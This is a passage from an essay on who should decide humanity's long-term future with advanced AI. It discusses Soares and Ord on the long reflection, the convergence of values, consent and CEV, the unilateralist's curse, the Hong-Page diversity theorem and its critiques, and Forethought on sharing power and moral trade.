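In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, makes a simpler case that does not depend on the details of CEV. He would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration to manage the arrival of advanced AI, but he does not expect one. He thinks a small group will probably have to take some drastic step to stop anyone from destroying the world with AI. He still considers it morally imperative that no small group directly decides how the future goes.

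If the Romans had been able to fix their morals permanently 2,000 years ago, he argues, we would now think it a tragedy, and he sees no reason to suppose that our own society has finished improving. Permanently fixing the opinions of a company, a nation or all of present-day humanity would be the same mistake, so he rejects an immediate, binding world vote on everything as firmly as he rejects a dictator. The group should end the emergency and then hand the large questions to some process that lets moral views develop. It could take its time over this, because the danger would have passed.

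The philosopher Toby Ord has a similar plan. In *The Precipice* (2020) he proposes that humanity first make itself safe from extinction and permanent collapse, and then take as long as it needs to work out what kind of future would be best, a stage he calls the long reflection. Most people would carry on with their lives during the debate, and humanity could take some bold steps before it ended if it was confident enough about each one. If people never fully agreed, Ord would try to reconcile the remaining views as well as possible. The philosopher William MacAskill defends the idea in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), though he doubts that it will happen in full and treats it as an ideal to approximate. Soares would prefer a short reflection if that is enough, and thinks that AI could do much of the work quickly.

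In the long reflection real people do the thinking, whereas in CEV a machine predicts what they would think. Real people can protest along the way, and any endorsement they give is actual rather than predicted. But some group has to stop everybody else from making irreversible choices in the meantime, perhaps for centuries, and then give up that power. The economist Robin Hanson objects that this would take something like a strong world government, which might become permanent. It could also decide which opinions people got to hear.

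Soares is confident that alignment researchers, who try to make AI do what people intend, would give it up. He says all the serious ones he knows of are trying to avoid imposing their own values. Even if that is true, they may not be the people who end up in control.

### Would people's values converge?

Soares also suggests that it should not matter who does the job, because a good process would lead to the same result whoever started it. He guesses that extrapolating his own wishes would differ little, if at all, from extrapolating everyone's. Leibo and colleagues think CEV depends on the idea that rational people would converge on one ethics, which they reject. Yudkowsky's version needs only partial agreement, but the less agreement there is, the less the AI can do.

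Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, is the most detailed test of this assumption. They ask whether most people with power would come to hold the correct view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it. If so, even a world dictator might do well. A surprising number of readers of early drafts believed this, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think it is unlikely.

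They do not find present agreement very reassuring. Almost everyone values health and wealth, but largely because these are useful for many other purposes, so two people who both want better hospitals may disagree completely about what to do once everybody is healthy. People also have reasons to conform. In 1890, under pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation and the Church gave up polygamy. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. And people have done little moral reflection so far, so their views may be close now even if more reflection would drive them far apart, just as two walkers who set off from the same spot are still close together after ten metres, whatever directions they took.

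Past moral progress is weak evidence too, because anyone raised with modern values will think that history has been moving in the right direction. The causes of past progress may also stop working. Oppressed groups won many of their rights by organising and protesting, but chickens and people who do not yet exist cannot do this. People who become richer would not necessarily use their wealth for the good of others. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, around 6 per cent of what their fortunes would earn at a 5 per cent return.

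Their main argument covers two possibilities about morality. Moral realists believe that there are moral facts which hold whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, people have something to converge on, and advanced AI might help them find it. But the truth could be strange and demanding, and very different from what people want now. Philosophers disagree about whether believing that something is wrong necessarily gives a person some motive to avoid it. If it does, people may avoid learning truths that would make them act against their own interests. If it doesn't, they may learn the truth and carry on as before, like someone who agrees that they ought to give more to charity but still doesn't.

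Anti-realists deny that there are such facts. On the simplest version, "better" means "what I prefer", and since people's preferences differ, no single future can satisfy them all. On a more sophisticated version, it means what each person would prefer after ideal reflection. This is closer to CEV, but someone has to say what counts as ideal. If there were one objectively correct way to reflect, that would be a moral fact of the kind anti-realists doubt. If each person chooses their own way, there is no obvious reason for them all to reach the same conclusions.

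Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with two people who both become classical utilitarians, and so agree that only the total balance of pleasure over suffering matters. They still have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences are best, and what kinds of brain or machine produce them most efficiently. Most possible experiences have never been had by anyone. People who also value knowledge or beauty would have to decide how to weigh them against pleasure, and by what formula. Moorhouse and MacAskill call these choices "free parameters". Reflecting on one's values involves more of them, such as how much weight to give first intuitions and how far from one's present self one is willing to go.

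But Moorhouse and MacAskill set a high standard, because they are asking about a future that achieves most of the value it possibly could, and they argue elsewhere that small moral mistakes would lose most of it. Yudkowsky guessed that people would want only "emergency first aid" from CEV and would decide the rest for themselves. People could disagree about the best possible experience and still agree that nobody should release a lethal virus. Some of the obstacles that Moorhouse and MacAskill describe also concern whether real people would act on good advice. These are less of a problem for a group that follows people's predicted wishes without waiting for them to take the advice, but such a group might do things that most living people would reject.

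So the case for a few people acting for everyone is strongest when they prevent disasters, and much weaker when they choose among good futures. Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in compromise and trade between people whose values still differ.

### The starting point shapes the result

CEV is meant to keep the programmers' values out of the outcome, but the programmers still have to decide whose wishes to extrapolate. Arbital proposes everyone now alive, including small children and tribes that have never heard of AI. This leaves out the dead, animals and people not yet born. If the living would want to include them after reflection, the AI can add them later, whereas including animals at the start might be impossible to undo. The living are also the only ones who can complain now, which makes them an easy group to agree on.

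A reader commenting below the Arbital article disputes that this group is an obvious choice. A rich person might want influence to match people's present power, a traditionalist might include everyone who has ever lived, and a parent of many children might count future generations. The commenter also notes that equal votes would greatly reduce the influence of investors, regulators and AI researchers, the people best able to start a fight over the result. Giving more weight to the powerful might be safer if the aim is to avoid conflict, but it seems wrong if the aim is fairness, so the proposal can't fully serve both aims.

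The method of extrapolation matters as much as the group. A commenter on Soares's post compares human values to train lines that share a track as far as West Oakland and then separate. The shared track could be extended in several ways, and the choice among them will always reflect somebody's values, which the commenter accepts so long as people admit it. Another commenter replied that people would agree about slavery, though not about ice cream, and that only questions like slavery need a common answer. But many important questions are unlike either. Informed people might still disagree about how much animals matter or how many people there should be, and they can't all get their own way on these questions as they can with ice cream.

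Small errors in the method could also be disastrous. An earlier suggestion was to settle conflicts by bargaining and, if the talks failed, to give each person an equal chance of becoming dictator. In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note to the Arbital article accepting Thomas Cederborg's criticism of this idea. Suppose 1 per cent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For everyone else, the expected value of failed talks is then 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, slightly worse than nothing. They would do better to let the 1 per cent have everything in return for not building hell. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who could miss this, possibly including himself, was not reliable enough to carry out CEV.

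Yudkowsky concedes that the programmers' choices might have a huge effect, but adds that a bird singing outside their window might too. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects a decision to be free of its makers' influence. But the programmers, unlike the bird, can be held responsible, and they could have consulted other people about the method. Yudkowsky also allows himself "at least three tries" at a definition that works, which gives the programmers some power to pick the answer.

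### What people would agree to and what they have agreed to

Even a perfect prediction would not be consent. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wrote in 1973 that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". In his example, he would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before he found out that it was valuable, but that does not entitle the buyer to have it for $100 on Wednesday. This objection does not apply to CEV in the same form, because CEV relies on what people would want if they knew more, not less. But suppose a dealer knows that your painting is worth only $50, and that you would gladly sell it for $100 if you knew this too. He still may not take the painting and leave you the money without asking you.

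The comparison with an unconscious patient also has a limit. Doctors rely on what she would want because they cannot ask her, and they have to stop if she wakes up and refuses. Yudkowsky accepts this rule between human beings, writing that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people are bad at predicting one another and too fond of interfering. He thinks a superhuman machine is different, since granting a foolish wish could kill Fred. That may justify overruling Fred if the machine's predictions are good enough, but Fred cannot check them, and the people who switch the machine on will have decided that they are good enough.

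Applbaum explains what is missing by distinguishing a person's wish from their will. A benevolent despot might protect everybody's rights and make them prosperous, but he would be like someone who gives you a present you wanted. The present gratifies your wish but does not represent your will, because you had no part in the decision. Applbaum also imagines neighbours who announce that every house on the street will be the colour that most of them prefer. They count your preference for blue, then come to paint your house yellow. Counting your preference does not make the decision yours.

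In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a society should do, but asks anyone who claims power on that basis, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know what a patient should eat without having any right to impose that diet. Estlund thinks that power needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who the wise are. Defenders of CEV can reply that they claim no special wisdom, since they follow everyone's wishes, but reasonable people can also disagree about whether an extrapolation of their wishes is still theirs.

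Estlund thinks that authority can exist without actual consent. In one example, after a plane crash, a flight attendant tells the passengers to help the injured, and one passenger refuses to accept her authority. Estlund argues that refusing is wrong, so the refusal has no effect and the passenger is still under her authority. This is probably the best support in Estlund's work for a few people acting for everyone in an emergency. But the argument applies only where refusing would be wrong, and the flight attendant's authority ends when the passengers are safe.

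Yudkowsky says that CEV would have no authority, that nobody would be obliged to change their opinion to agree with it, and that he only wants to avoid being "a jerk". This modesty is reasonable where beliefs are concerned. But the AI would still change the world that everyone lives in, including those who never accepted it, and somebody has to justify that.

According to Applbaum, founders who do not yet have the right to govern can still create conditions in which people are free enough to take part in governing themselves, and legitimate government may then develop over time. The ability to govern well does not give founders that right, just as being the best candidate for president does not make someone president. Applied to humanity, this view would allow a small group to stop a catastrophe and set up a process that others could join and change, but not to settle the long-term future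 based on a prediction of what everyone would endorse, however accurate.

### The unilateralist's curse

There may also be several such groups, each convinced that it knows what everyone would endorse, which brings back the unilateralist's curse, in which a single misjudgement is enough to commit everybody. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that even if all the actors care only about the common good, somebody will act more often than is best. If ten independent actors each have a 10 per cent chance of misjudging a harmful act as good, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

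*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder may well have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. In the same way, whoever acts alone tends to be the person who overestimated the benefits most. The EA Forum, a discussion site, lists these possible examples: leaks about weapons technology, a single country using geoengineering to cool the climate, and the introduction of rabbits to Australia.

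Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which discourages people from acting alone in these situations, and describe three ways to follow it. The first is to talk beforehand so that everybody has the same evidence and arguments. This corrects mistakes caused by missing information, but discussion can also introduce errors, as a later section explains.

The second is for each actor to allow for the curse in private, as a careful bidder lowers a bid. Suppose good and harmful acts are equally common, and each of the ten actors judges correctly nine times in ten. An actor who thinks an act is good should be 90 per cent confident before hearing from anyone else. If she learns that the other nine all judged it harmful, the odds that it is harmful are 9⁸ to 1, or about 43 million to one. This figure assumes that the actors' errors are independent, which they rarely are. If all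 nine have read the same misleading report, their shared judgement is little more evidence than one person's.

The third is to defer to the group even if you still think you are right. The group could vote, follow an existing law or leave the decision to an institution. The effect of a vote depends on how many of the ten have to approve.

| Approvals needed | Chance that a harmful act goes ahead | Chance that a good act goes ahead |
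|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 65% | Almost 100% |
| 2 of 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 6 of 10 | 0.015% | 99.8% |
| 10 of 10 | Almost 0% | 35% |

The last column assumes that each actor also has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging a good act as harmful. Requiring everyone's approval reverses the curse, because a single mistaken person can block something good. Majority voting works well in both cases, but only if people's errors are independent and they agree on what counts as good. If they want different things, a vote can show which side is larger but can't establish who is mistaken.

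Conformity also has drawbacks. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an online forum, argues that acting without society's consent has usually been beneficial, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour their principle. Reformers and scientists have often done things that most of their contemporaries opposed. The objection is strongest where others can reverse a mistake or refuse to copy it. It applies well to a heretic who publishes an unpopular book, which everyone is free to ignore, but less well to the release of rabbits in Australia, whose effects people there could not ignore.

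Soares's small group would have to weigh this against the danger of waiting. If the group believes the world is about to end, it will think conformity is too slow, but that belief may be the mistake that leads it to act when others would not. It could at least ask outsiders to check its reasoning, ideally people with no stake in the project.

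## The view that groups who think differently decide better

A group may ask outsiders to check its reasoning in the hope that they will catch mistakes all its members make. Some theorists apply this idea to the question of who should decide. They argue that people who think differently usually decide better together than similar people do, and sometimes better than the most able people would. The members of such a group differ in how they think, which is called cognitive diversity, but share a goal. The argument rests on three mathematical results, about votes, numerical guesses and searches.

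### Counting votes

Condorcet published the first result in 1785, in the same book as his voting cycles. Suppose three people vote on a question that has a right answer, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others. All three are right with probability 0.6³, or 21.6 per cent, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2 per cent. The majority is therefore right 64.8 per cent of the time. This rises to about 75 per cent with 11 such voters and 98 per cent with 101, and approaches 100 per cent as the group grows.

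This is Condorcet's jury theorem, which also implies that adding voters makes a majority less reliable when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2 per cent of the time, and the majority of a very large crowd is almost always wrong.

The theorem also requires the voters' mistakes to be independent. Here are four ways the mistakes of three voters could overlap if each voter is right 60 per cent of the time.

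| Pattern of mistakes | Majority is right (%) |
|---|---|
| All three always vote alike | 60 |
| Mistakes are independent | 64.8 |
| Mistakes mostly fall on different questions | 90 |
| Mistakes come in pairs | 40 |

To see where the last two figures come from, imagine ten questions. In the third row, two of the three voters are right on each of nine questions, with the voters taking turns being wrong, and all three are wrong on the tenth. In the fourth row, all three are right on four questions, but only one is right on each of the other six.

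Real voters often rely on the same sources. Suppose that half the time everybody follows one newspaper, which is right 60 per cent of the time, and that otherwise they judge independently. A crowd of 101 is then right about 79 per cent of the time, and a crowd of a billion only 80 per cent. More readers of the same newspaper cannot correct its mistakes, but people who read something else might. Cognitive diversity helps a group of voters to the extent that it stops them from making the same mistakes. (Discussion can make people's mistakes more alike, as a later section explains.)

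### Averaging guesses

Suppose three people guess a quantity whose true value is 50, and their guesses are 30, 60 and 75. They are off by 20, 10 and 25, so their average squared error is (400 + 100 + 625) / 3, or 375. The average of their guesses is 55, which is off by 5, so the crowd's squared error is 25. The variance of the guesses, meaning their average squared distance from 55, is (625 + 25 + 400) / 3, or 350. The crowd's squared error equals the average squared error minus the variance (375 − 350 = 25).

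Scott Page, who studies complex systems at the University of Michigan, calls the general rule the diversity prediction theorem:

Crowd's squared error = average squared error − variance of the guesses

For any set of guesses, the squared error of the crowd's average guess equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their guesses. Each person's error is the crowd's error plus the difference between that person's guess and the average guess. Squaring these sums and averaging them cancels the cross terms, because differences from an average add up to zero. Variance is never negative, so the crowd's squared error is never larger than its members' average squared error, though the best member may still do better than the crowd.

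The political theorist Hélène Landemore has written that, under this rule, one more unit of diversity reduces the crowd's error as much as one more unit of average ability. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, replies that nobody can change one term without changing the other. If the person who guessed 75 had guessed 90, the variance would have risen from 350 to 600. But the average squared error would have risen from 375 to 700, so the crowd's squared error would have risen from 25 to 100.

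Differences between guesses help when people err in opposite directions. If the guesses were 70, 75 and 80, all wrong in the same direction, the average squared error would be about 642 and the crowd's squared error would be 625, so averaging would remove hardly any of the error.

### Taking turns to search

Votes and averages combine answers that people already have. Page and the economist Lu Hong asked what happens when people search for an answer and build on one another's progress. They imagined a firm that tests 1,000 applicants, who all score between 60 and 90 per cent. The firm could hire the 20 highest scorers or 20 applicants at random. *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (Hong and Page, 2004) described conditions under which the random 20 would do better.

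In their computer simulation, the possible solutions to a problem are 2,000 points on a ring, each with a random value between 0 and 100. The problem solvers, or agents, are search rules made of three different numbers from 1 to 12. An agent with the rule (1, 4, 11) first checks the point one step clockwise and moves there if its value is higher. It then checks four steps ahead of wherever it is, then 11 steps, then one step again. It stops when none of its three jumps leads to a higher value. There are 12 × 11 × 10, or 1,320, such rules, since the order of the numbers matters. An agent's score is the average value of the points where it stops, over all 2,000 starting points.

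The agents in a group take turns searching. The first searches until it gets stuck, the next starts from that point, and they continue until no agent can improve the solution. Hong and Page compared groups of the highest-scoring agents with groups drawn at random. They measured diversity by comparing two rules position by position and counting how often the numbers differed.

| Group | Best agents' score | Random agents' score | Best agents' diversity (%) | Random agents' diversity (%) |
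|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 agents, jumps up to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 | 70.98 | 90.99 |
| 20 agents, jumps up to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 | 74.95 | 91.46 |
| 10 agents, jumps up to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 | 73.69 | 94.31 |

These are averages over 50 trials. The random groups did better in all three settings, by between about 0.9 and 2.6 points.

The best agents do worse as a group because they are too similar. On any one ring, certain jumps work well, and the top agents tend to share them. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) lists the nine best agents on one ring. All nine used jumps of 4 and 12, and together they had only five of the 12 possible jumps. Nine random agents would have about 11 on average. When one of the top agents gets stuck, the others are often stuck there too.

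The agents in the random groups were also almost as able individually as the best agents. In one run that Hong and Page describe, the best of the 1,320 agents scored 87.3 alone and the worst scored 84.3.

Hong and Page acknowledge some of their model's limits. It omits communication and learning, and they note that people with very different perspectives may not understand each other's solutions. They also warn that demographically diverse groups, even when their members think differently, often have more conflict and less trust, which the model also omits.

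### A theorem about copies

Hong and Page added a theorem to explain their result. It assumes that all agents want to reach the same single best solution and never move to a worse one. It also assumes that no agent always finds the best solution, that for every other solution at least one agent will move on from it, and that one agent is better on average than all the rest. Under these conditions, with probability one, there are group sizes for which a random group beats a group of the same size made up of the best agents from a larger random draw.

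Romaniega gives a small example with four possible solutions and three agents.

| Starting solution | Value | Agent 1 moves to | Agent 2 moves to | Agent 3 moves to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | B | A | B |
| B | 0.5 | B | C | B |
| C | 0.75 | D | C | C |
| D | 1 | D | D | D |

Agent 1 is the best, with an average of 0.75, while the others average about 0.69. But agent 1 gets stuck at B, and any number of copies of it would get stuck there too. Agents 1 and 2 together always reach D, because agent 2 moves from B to C and agent 1 moves from C to D.

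The mathematician Abigail Thompson argues in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem amounts to little more than this. Her example uses a die whose six faces stand for six agents, of which agent 1 is the best. Rolling the die 50 times picks a random group of 50, which will almost certainly include all six agents. Rolling it 10,000 times and keeping the best 50 results gives 50 copies of agent 1. The first group wins because it contains agent 1 and the other five.

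Thompson also found an error in the proof. If two solutions have equal value, agents can go back and forth between them without finding a better one, and the random group may do no better than the best agent. Assuming that no two solutions have the same value repairs the proof. Page replied in 2015 that his book had already excluded her counterexample, but Romaniega says the condition printed in the book does not exclude it.

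Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, calls Thompson's mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, and says Thompson does not appreciate how social scientists use mathematics. Grim and colleagues treat the problem of ties as minor. They seem right that the corrected theorem is true. But Thompson also complains that the theorem is trivial, which concerns how much anyone can learn from it, even if it is true, when its conclusion is so close to its assumptions.

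The copies are a bigger problem for applying the theorem than for proving it. In his book *The Difference* (2007), Page told employers to keep the theorem in mind when choosing 200 people from thousands of applicants. But employers cannot hire copies of their best applicant, and the theorem does not compare the 200 best people with 200 others. It also assumes that copies gain nothing by working together. Thompson points out that ten copies of a house-painting algorithm would all paint the same wall, whereas ten people would divide up the walls.

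Romaniega goes further and says that no group without agent 1 could beat agent 1 in the example above. This appears to be wrong, because agents 2 and 3 together reach C from A, B or C, and so average about 0.81 against agent 1's 0.75. Two weaker agents that get stuck in different places can therefore beat the best agent, or any number of copies of it. But the best pair in the example does include agent 1.

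### What the simulation depends on

The theorem does not apply to the ring. If the agents reach the second-best point, none of them can leave it unless the best point lies within the next 12 steps clockwise. This breaks the theorem's condition that some agent can always move on. The simulation's results therefore have to be judged without the theorem's support.

Thompson reproduced Hong and Page's result but thinks randomness explains it, since random choices often improve a computer's search. The groups she built to have the highest possible diversity on their measure did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She adds that because the measure counts disagreements between rules, one could just as well call it "hostility" and conclude that firms should hire people who dislike each other.

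Singer (2019), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, defends the original explanation and says the dispute shows that people need to be clearer about how they measure diversity. On Hong and Page's measure, the rules (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) are as different as two rules can be, because no number is in the same position, yet they contain the same jumps. Grim and colleagues instead counted how many of the possible jumps a group's members had between them. The groups they built without randomness, to cover as many jumps as possible, clearly beat the random ones. This is a good answer to Thompson on the cause of the result, though Kuehn thinks Thompson's discussion of randomness is valuable for theories of democracy.

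In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) attribute the random groups' success to their ability to try all or almost all of the possible jumps. With ten agents and 12 possible jumps, nearly half of all random groups have every jump, and most of the rest lack only one. A real committee with a hard problem can seldom try so many of its options.

Another difficulty is that the values on the ring are random. Neighbouring points have nothing in common, so doing well on one ring does not help an agent on the next. Grim and colleagues say that the best agents are better described as lucky than as expert. An expert at judging the fuel economy of this year's cars, by contrast, should also be good at judging next year's.

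They therefore made the ring smoother by giving random values to only some points and joining these with straight lines. An agent's score on one smooth ring helped predict its score on another, so it made more sense to call the best agents experts. They repeated Hong and Page's comparison on the original rough ring, with groups of nine. The random agents averaged 94.82 and the best agents 92.53, and the random group won 97.6 per cent of 1,000 runs. But once the random points were more than about four steps apart on average, the best agents won narrowly. At six steps, the best agents scored 0.760 and the random agents 0.756, on a scale from 0 to 1.

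Diversity regained its advantage when Grim and colleagues allowed longer jumps, once the longest jump was roughly three times the average gap. It also did better when all the agents searched at once and then moved together to the best point any of them had found. As groups got larger, the advantage shifted from the best agents to random ones. In many settings, a mixture of the two did better than either alone.

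Reijula and Kuorikoski had already argued in *The Diversity-Ability Trade-Off in Scientific Problem Solving* (2021) that the original ring is too simple for ability to matter. They added a "stairway" of rising values that agents with the right jumps could climb. Groups of the best agents did better when they were small and the stairway required few kinds of jump, while random groups did slightly better when groups were larger and more kinds of jump were required. They also tested an earlier model of Hong and Page's in which a solution is a string of yes-or-no decisions. Once they varied the starting point and the order in which agents applied their rules, neither kind of group was systematically better.

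Wallrich (2022), in *Groups of diverse problem-solvers outperform groups of highest-ability problem-solvers*, repeated both Hong and Page's simulation and the version with smoother rings. He qualifies the claim in his title with "most of the time", but how often diverse groups do better depends on which settings one counts. These tests support the claim that diversity can beat ability, but not the slogan that it "trumps" ability. People have nonetheless used the slogan widely. Grim and colleagues found Hong and Page's work cited in the case for a diversity requirement at the University of California, Los Angeles, and in a brief to the US Supreme Court about diversity in the armed forces.

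How closely group members work together also matters. Simulations in *Group problem solving* (2024) explore a trade-off in which less contact keeps people's ideas varied for longer but slows the spread of good solutions.

### Landemore's case for including everyone

Landemore used these results to defend rule by the many. She models democracy as a discussion in which everyone takes part as an equal, followed by a majority vote. Nobody can predict what problems a country will face over the coming decades, so nobody knows which ways of thinking it will need. The simplest way to have them all available is to include everyone. She calls this idea "Numbers Trump Ability". Because a whole population cannot hold one discussion, she would replace elected representatives with people chosen by lot.

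This view is appealing for decisions about humanity, which are often new. On the rough ring, success at one problem did not predict success at the next. The same may be true of judging the danger of sending messages to the stars, because astronomers know a great deal about transmitters, but nobody has ever found out whether a judgement about aliens was correct. Climate policy is different because scientists can test many of their predictions within a few years, so there seems to be more reason to trust people with a good record.

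Romaniega mainly criticizes Landemore's use of the theorem. She has written that a random group of people who think differently does better than "a bunch of Einsteins". He replies that the theorem assumes a bunch of Einsteins is no better than one Einstein, who sometimes fails to find the best solution. He adds that under these assumptions a large enough random group always finds it, and also includes an Einstein.

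He also objects that Page and Landemore misdescribe what the theorem requires of its agents. Page writes that one must be able to list all the points where each agent can get stuck, and takes this to mean that the agents are smart. Landemore follows Page, requiring people who are "relatively smart (or not too dumb)". But an agent that always moved to the worst possible solution would meet Page's stated condition, since its list would have one entry. The theorem needs the much stronger assumption that no agent ever makes a solution worse.

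That assumption is hard to accept in politics. Landemore argues that one more uninformed person will at most delay a good decision, because discussion filters out bad ideas. Romaniega answers with his own theorem, which compares two groups. The members of the first are rather alike, but each of them always keeps or improves the current solution. The members of the second have a much wider range of approaches, but one of them makes one particular solution worse. If another member then reverses this change, it counts as a disagreement in the model and the discussion ends. The less diverse group always reaches the best solution, while the more diverse one sometimes stops before reaching it.

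This result depends as much on its assumptions as Hong and Page's does, because few real groups would give up after a single reversal. Romaniega doesn't claim any social content for it. But it shows that Landemore's conclusion depends on how well discussion corrects mistakes, which neither theorem can establish. In Hong and Page's theorem, a large random group always ends up agreeing on the right answer. Landemore accepts that discussion rarely produces unanimity, so the theorem cannot describe the kind of discussion she has in mind.

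Uncertainty about future problems does not clearly favour including everyone either, because if nobody knows which skills will matter, nobody can tell who will help and who will get in the way. Romaniega thinks that Landemore's reasoning, once corrected, would support requiring a minimum level of ability, or giving everyone at least one vote and the better informed extra votes. But somebody would have to design a test of ability or knowledge, and he offers no way to choose examiners whom everybody would accept. A test could also reduce the variety the group needs.

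Judging by Hong and Page's own figures, group size matters less than Landemore's slogan implies. Doubling a random group from 10 agents to 20 raised its score only from 94.53 to 94.72, because the first 10 already had nearly all the jumps. If real problems were like this, a small group chosen by lot would gain most of the benefit, and a vote of eight billion people would add little. But people have far more than 12 ways of thinking, and an assembly of 105 could easily miss the rare ones.

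### Evidence from real teams

Reijula and Kuorikoski observe that the main support for Hong and Page's claim comes from models, not controlled experiments. Studies of existing teams cannot easily separate the effects of diversity from those of ability, because the people who put teams together usually consider both.

Wallrich and colleagues combined the results of more than 600 reports in *The Relationship Between Team Diversity and Team Performance* (2024). Teams with more demographic, job-related or cognitive diversity performed slightly better on average, but the correlation for each type was below 0.1, which means that each accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in performance. The relationship was somewhat stronger for complex or creative tasks, which fits the idea that diversity helps most with hard problems.

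Ability has a stronger relationship with performance. *Do Smarter Teams Do Better* (Devine and Philips, 2001) found a correlation of about 0.3 between a team's average score on cognitive ability tests and its performance, which would account for about 9 per cent of the variation. Neither figure shows what happens when a team gives up some ability to gain more diversity, which was Hong and Page's question. But together they make it unlikely that employers could generally do better by ignoring test scores and hiring at random.

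Diversity is more likely to help in contests open to outsiders. In *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (2010), Jeppesen and Lakhani studied 166 scientific problems that companies had put to more than 12,000 outside scientists. People were more likely to produce a winning solution when their field was further from that of the problem. This resembles the version of the simulation in which all the agents search at once and the group keeps the best result. A company can keep the best result because it can test the proposed solutions in a laboratory, but humanity cannot try out several policies on messages to the stars and keep the one that works.

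### A goal that everybody shares

All the agents on the ring share the same values. If one of them thinks point 40 is better than point 28, so do the rest, so any improvement is an improvement for the whole group. Romaniega lists this as the theorem's first assumption and says that political philosophers do not usually assume it. The other two results have a similar limit, because the jury theorem applies only when there is a right answer and Page's rule only when there is a true value.

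The relay can break down if its members want different things. Suppose the three blocs that disagreed about messages to the stars start with a policy of licensing messages. The bloc that thinks all messages are dangerous replaces licensing with a ban. The bloc that wants freedom then replaces the ban with freedom, and the bloc that prefers supervision brings back licensing. Each bloc has improved the policy by its own standards, and the cycle repeats forever. Adding members with new ideas would not necessarily end it, because the blocs disagree about what they want.

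These models therefore support cognitive diversity when nearly everyone wants the same result, such as stopping a lethal virus. In such cases, a group has good reason to look for people who approach the problem in different ways. The models do not directly support value diversity. A separate argument for sharing power among people with different values does not depend on whether they solve problems better.

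Differences in values may still lead to differences in thinking. Hong and Page accept that people's preferences can shape how they see a problem. George Wald dreaded contact with aliens and Philip Morrison welcomed it, so Wald might have looked for dangers that Morrison would never have thought of. But a group could get this benefit by inviting Wald as a witness, without giving him a vote.

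## The view that power should be shared among people with different values

Some writers want people with different values to hold power, not only to give evidence to those who do. A committee that hears George Wald only as a witness can send its message to the stars despite his objections. If it needs his vote, it may have to change its plans or offer him something in return. These writers think this pressure leads to better decisions, apart from whether it is fair.

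### Hearing from people who disagree

John Stuart Mill made the classic case for dissent in *On Liberty* (1859). An unpopular opinion may be true, and anyone who silences it assumes that they cannot be wrong. It may be partly true, and supply something that the accepted opinion lacks. Even if it is false, people who never have to answer it tend to forget the reasons for their own view. Mill thought that people should hear opposing arguments from someone who believes them, not just from a teacher's summary.

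Mill was defending free speech, which people can have without power. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) he went further, arguing that people's interests are safe only if they can stand up for them themselves, and that no society keeps improving for long unless its strongest power has a rival.

*The value of moral diversity*, a 2026 essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, applies similar reasoning to a future in which AI has left a limited number of "powerholders" in control of most resources. A lone dictator might be surrounded only by yes-men, human or artificial, who never argue for values he does not already hold. Several rulers with different ideologies could challenge one another as equals, provided they did not each listen only to flatterers. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from having between ten and a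 hundred powerholders instead of one.

A rare moral view might also contain an insight that others would accept if somebody developed it well. Outsiders could develop it, but they might lack the means, and powerholders might not take them seriously. Forethought thinks that beyond about 10,000 powerholders, adding more would no longer help by bringing in possible champions for rare views. A group that size would probably include a "superreflector", someone who has AI build the best case for every known moral view and invent millions of new views. The 10,000 figure rests on a guess that between one person in ten and one in 10,000 would do this.

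### Bargains between moral opponents

People can also gain from their differences without changing their minds. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes exchanges that people with different moral views each consider an improvement by their own standards. In one example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. The gifts would largely cancel out, so they agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both admire.

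The deal can work even if each thinks their own side's campaigners are more effective. Suppose Rebecca thinks hers are twice as effective as Christopher's. His $1,000 then undoes only $500 of her gift, so without a deal she expects $500 worth of progress on gun rights. With the deal, $2,000 goes to Oxfam, so she should accept if a dollar for Oxfam is more than a quarter as valuable to her as a dollar for gun rights. Christopher can do the same calculation for gun control. Nobody has to compare how strongly Rebecca and Christopher feel, a comparison that causes trouble for many voting rules.

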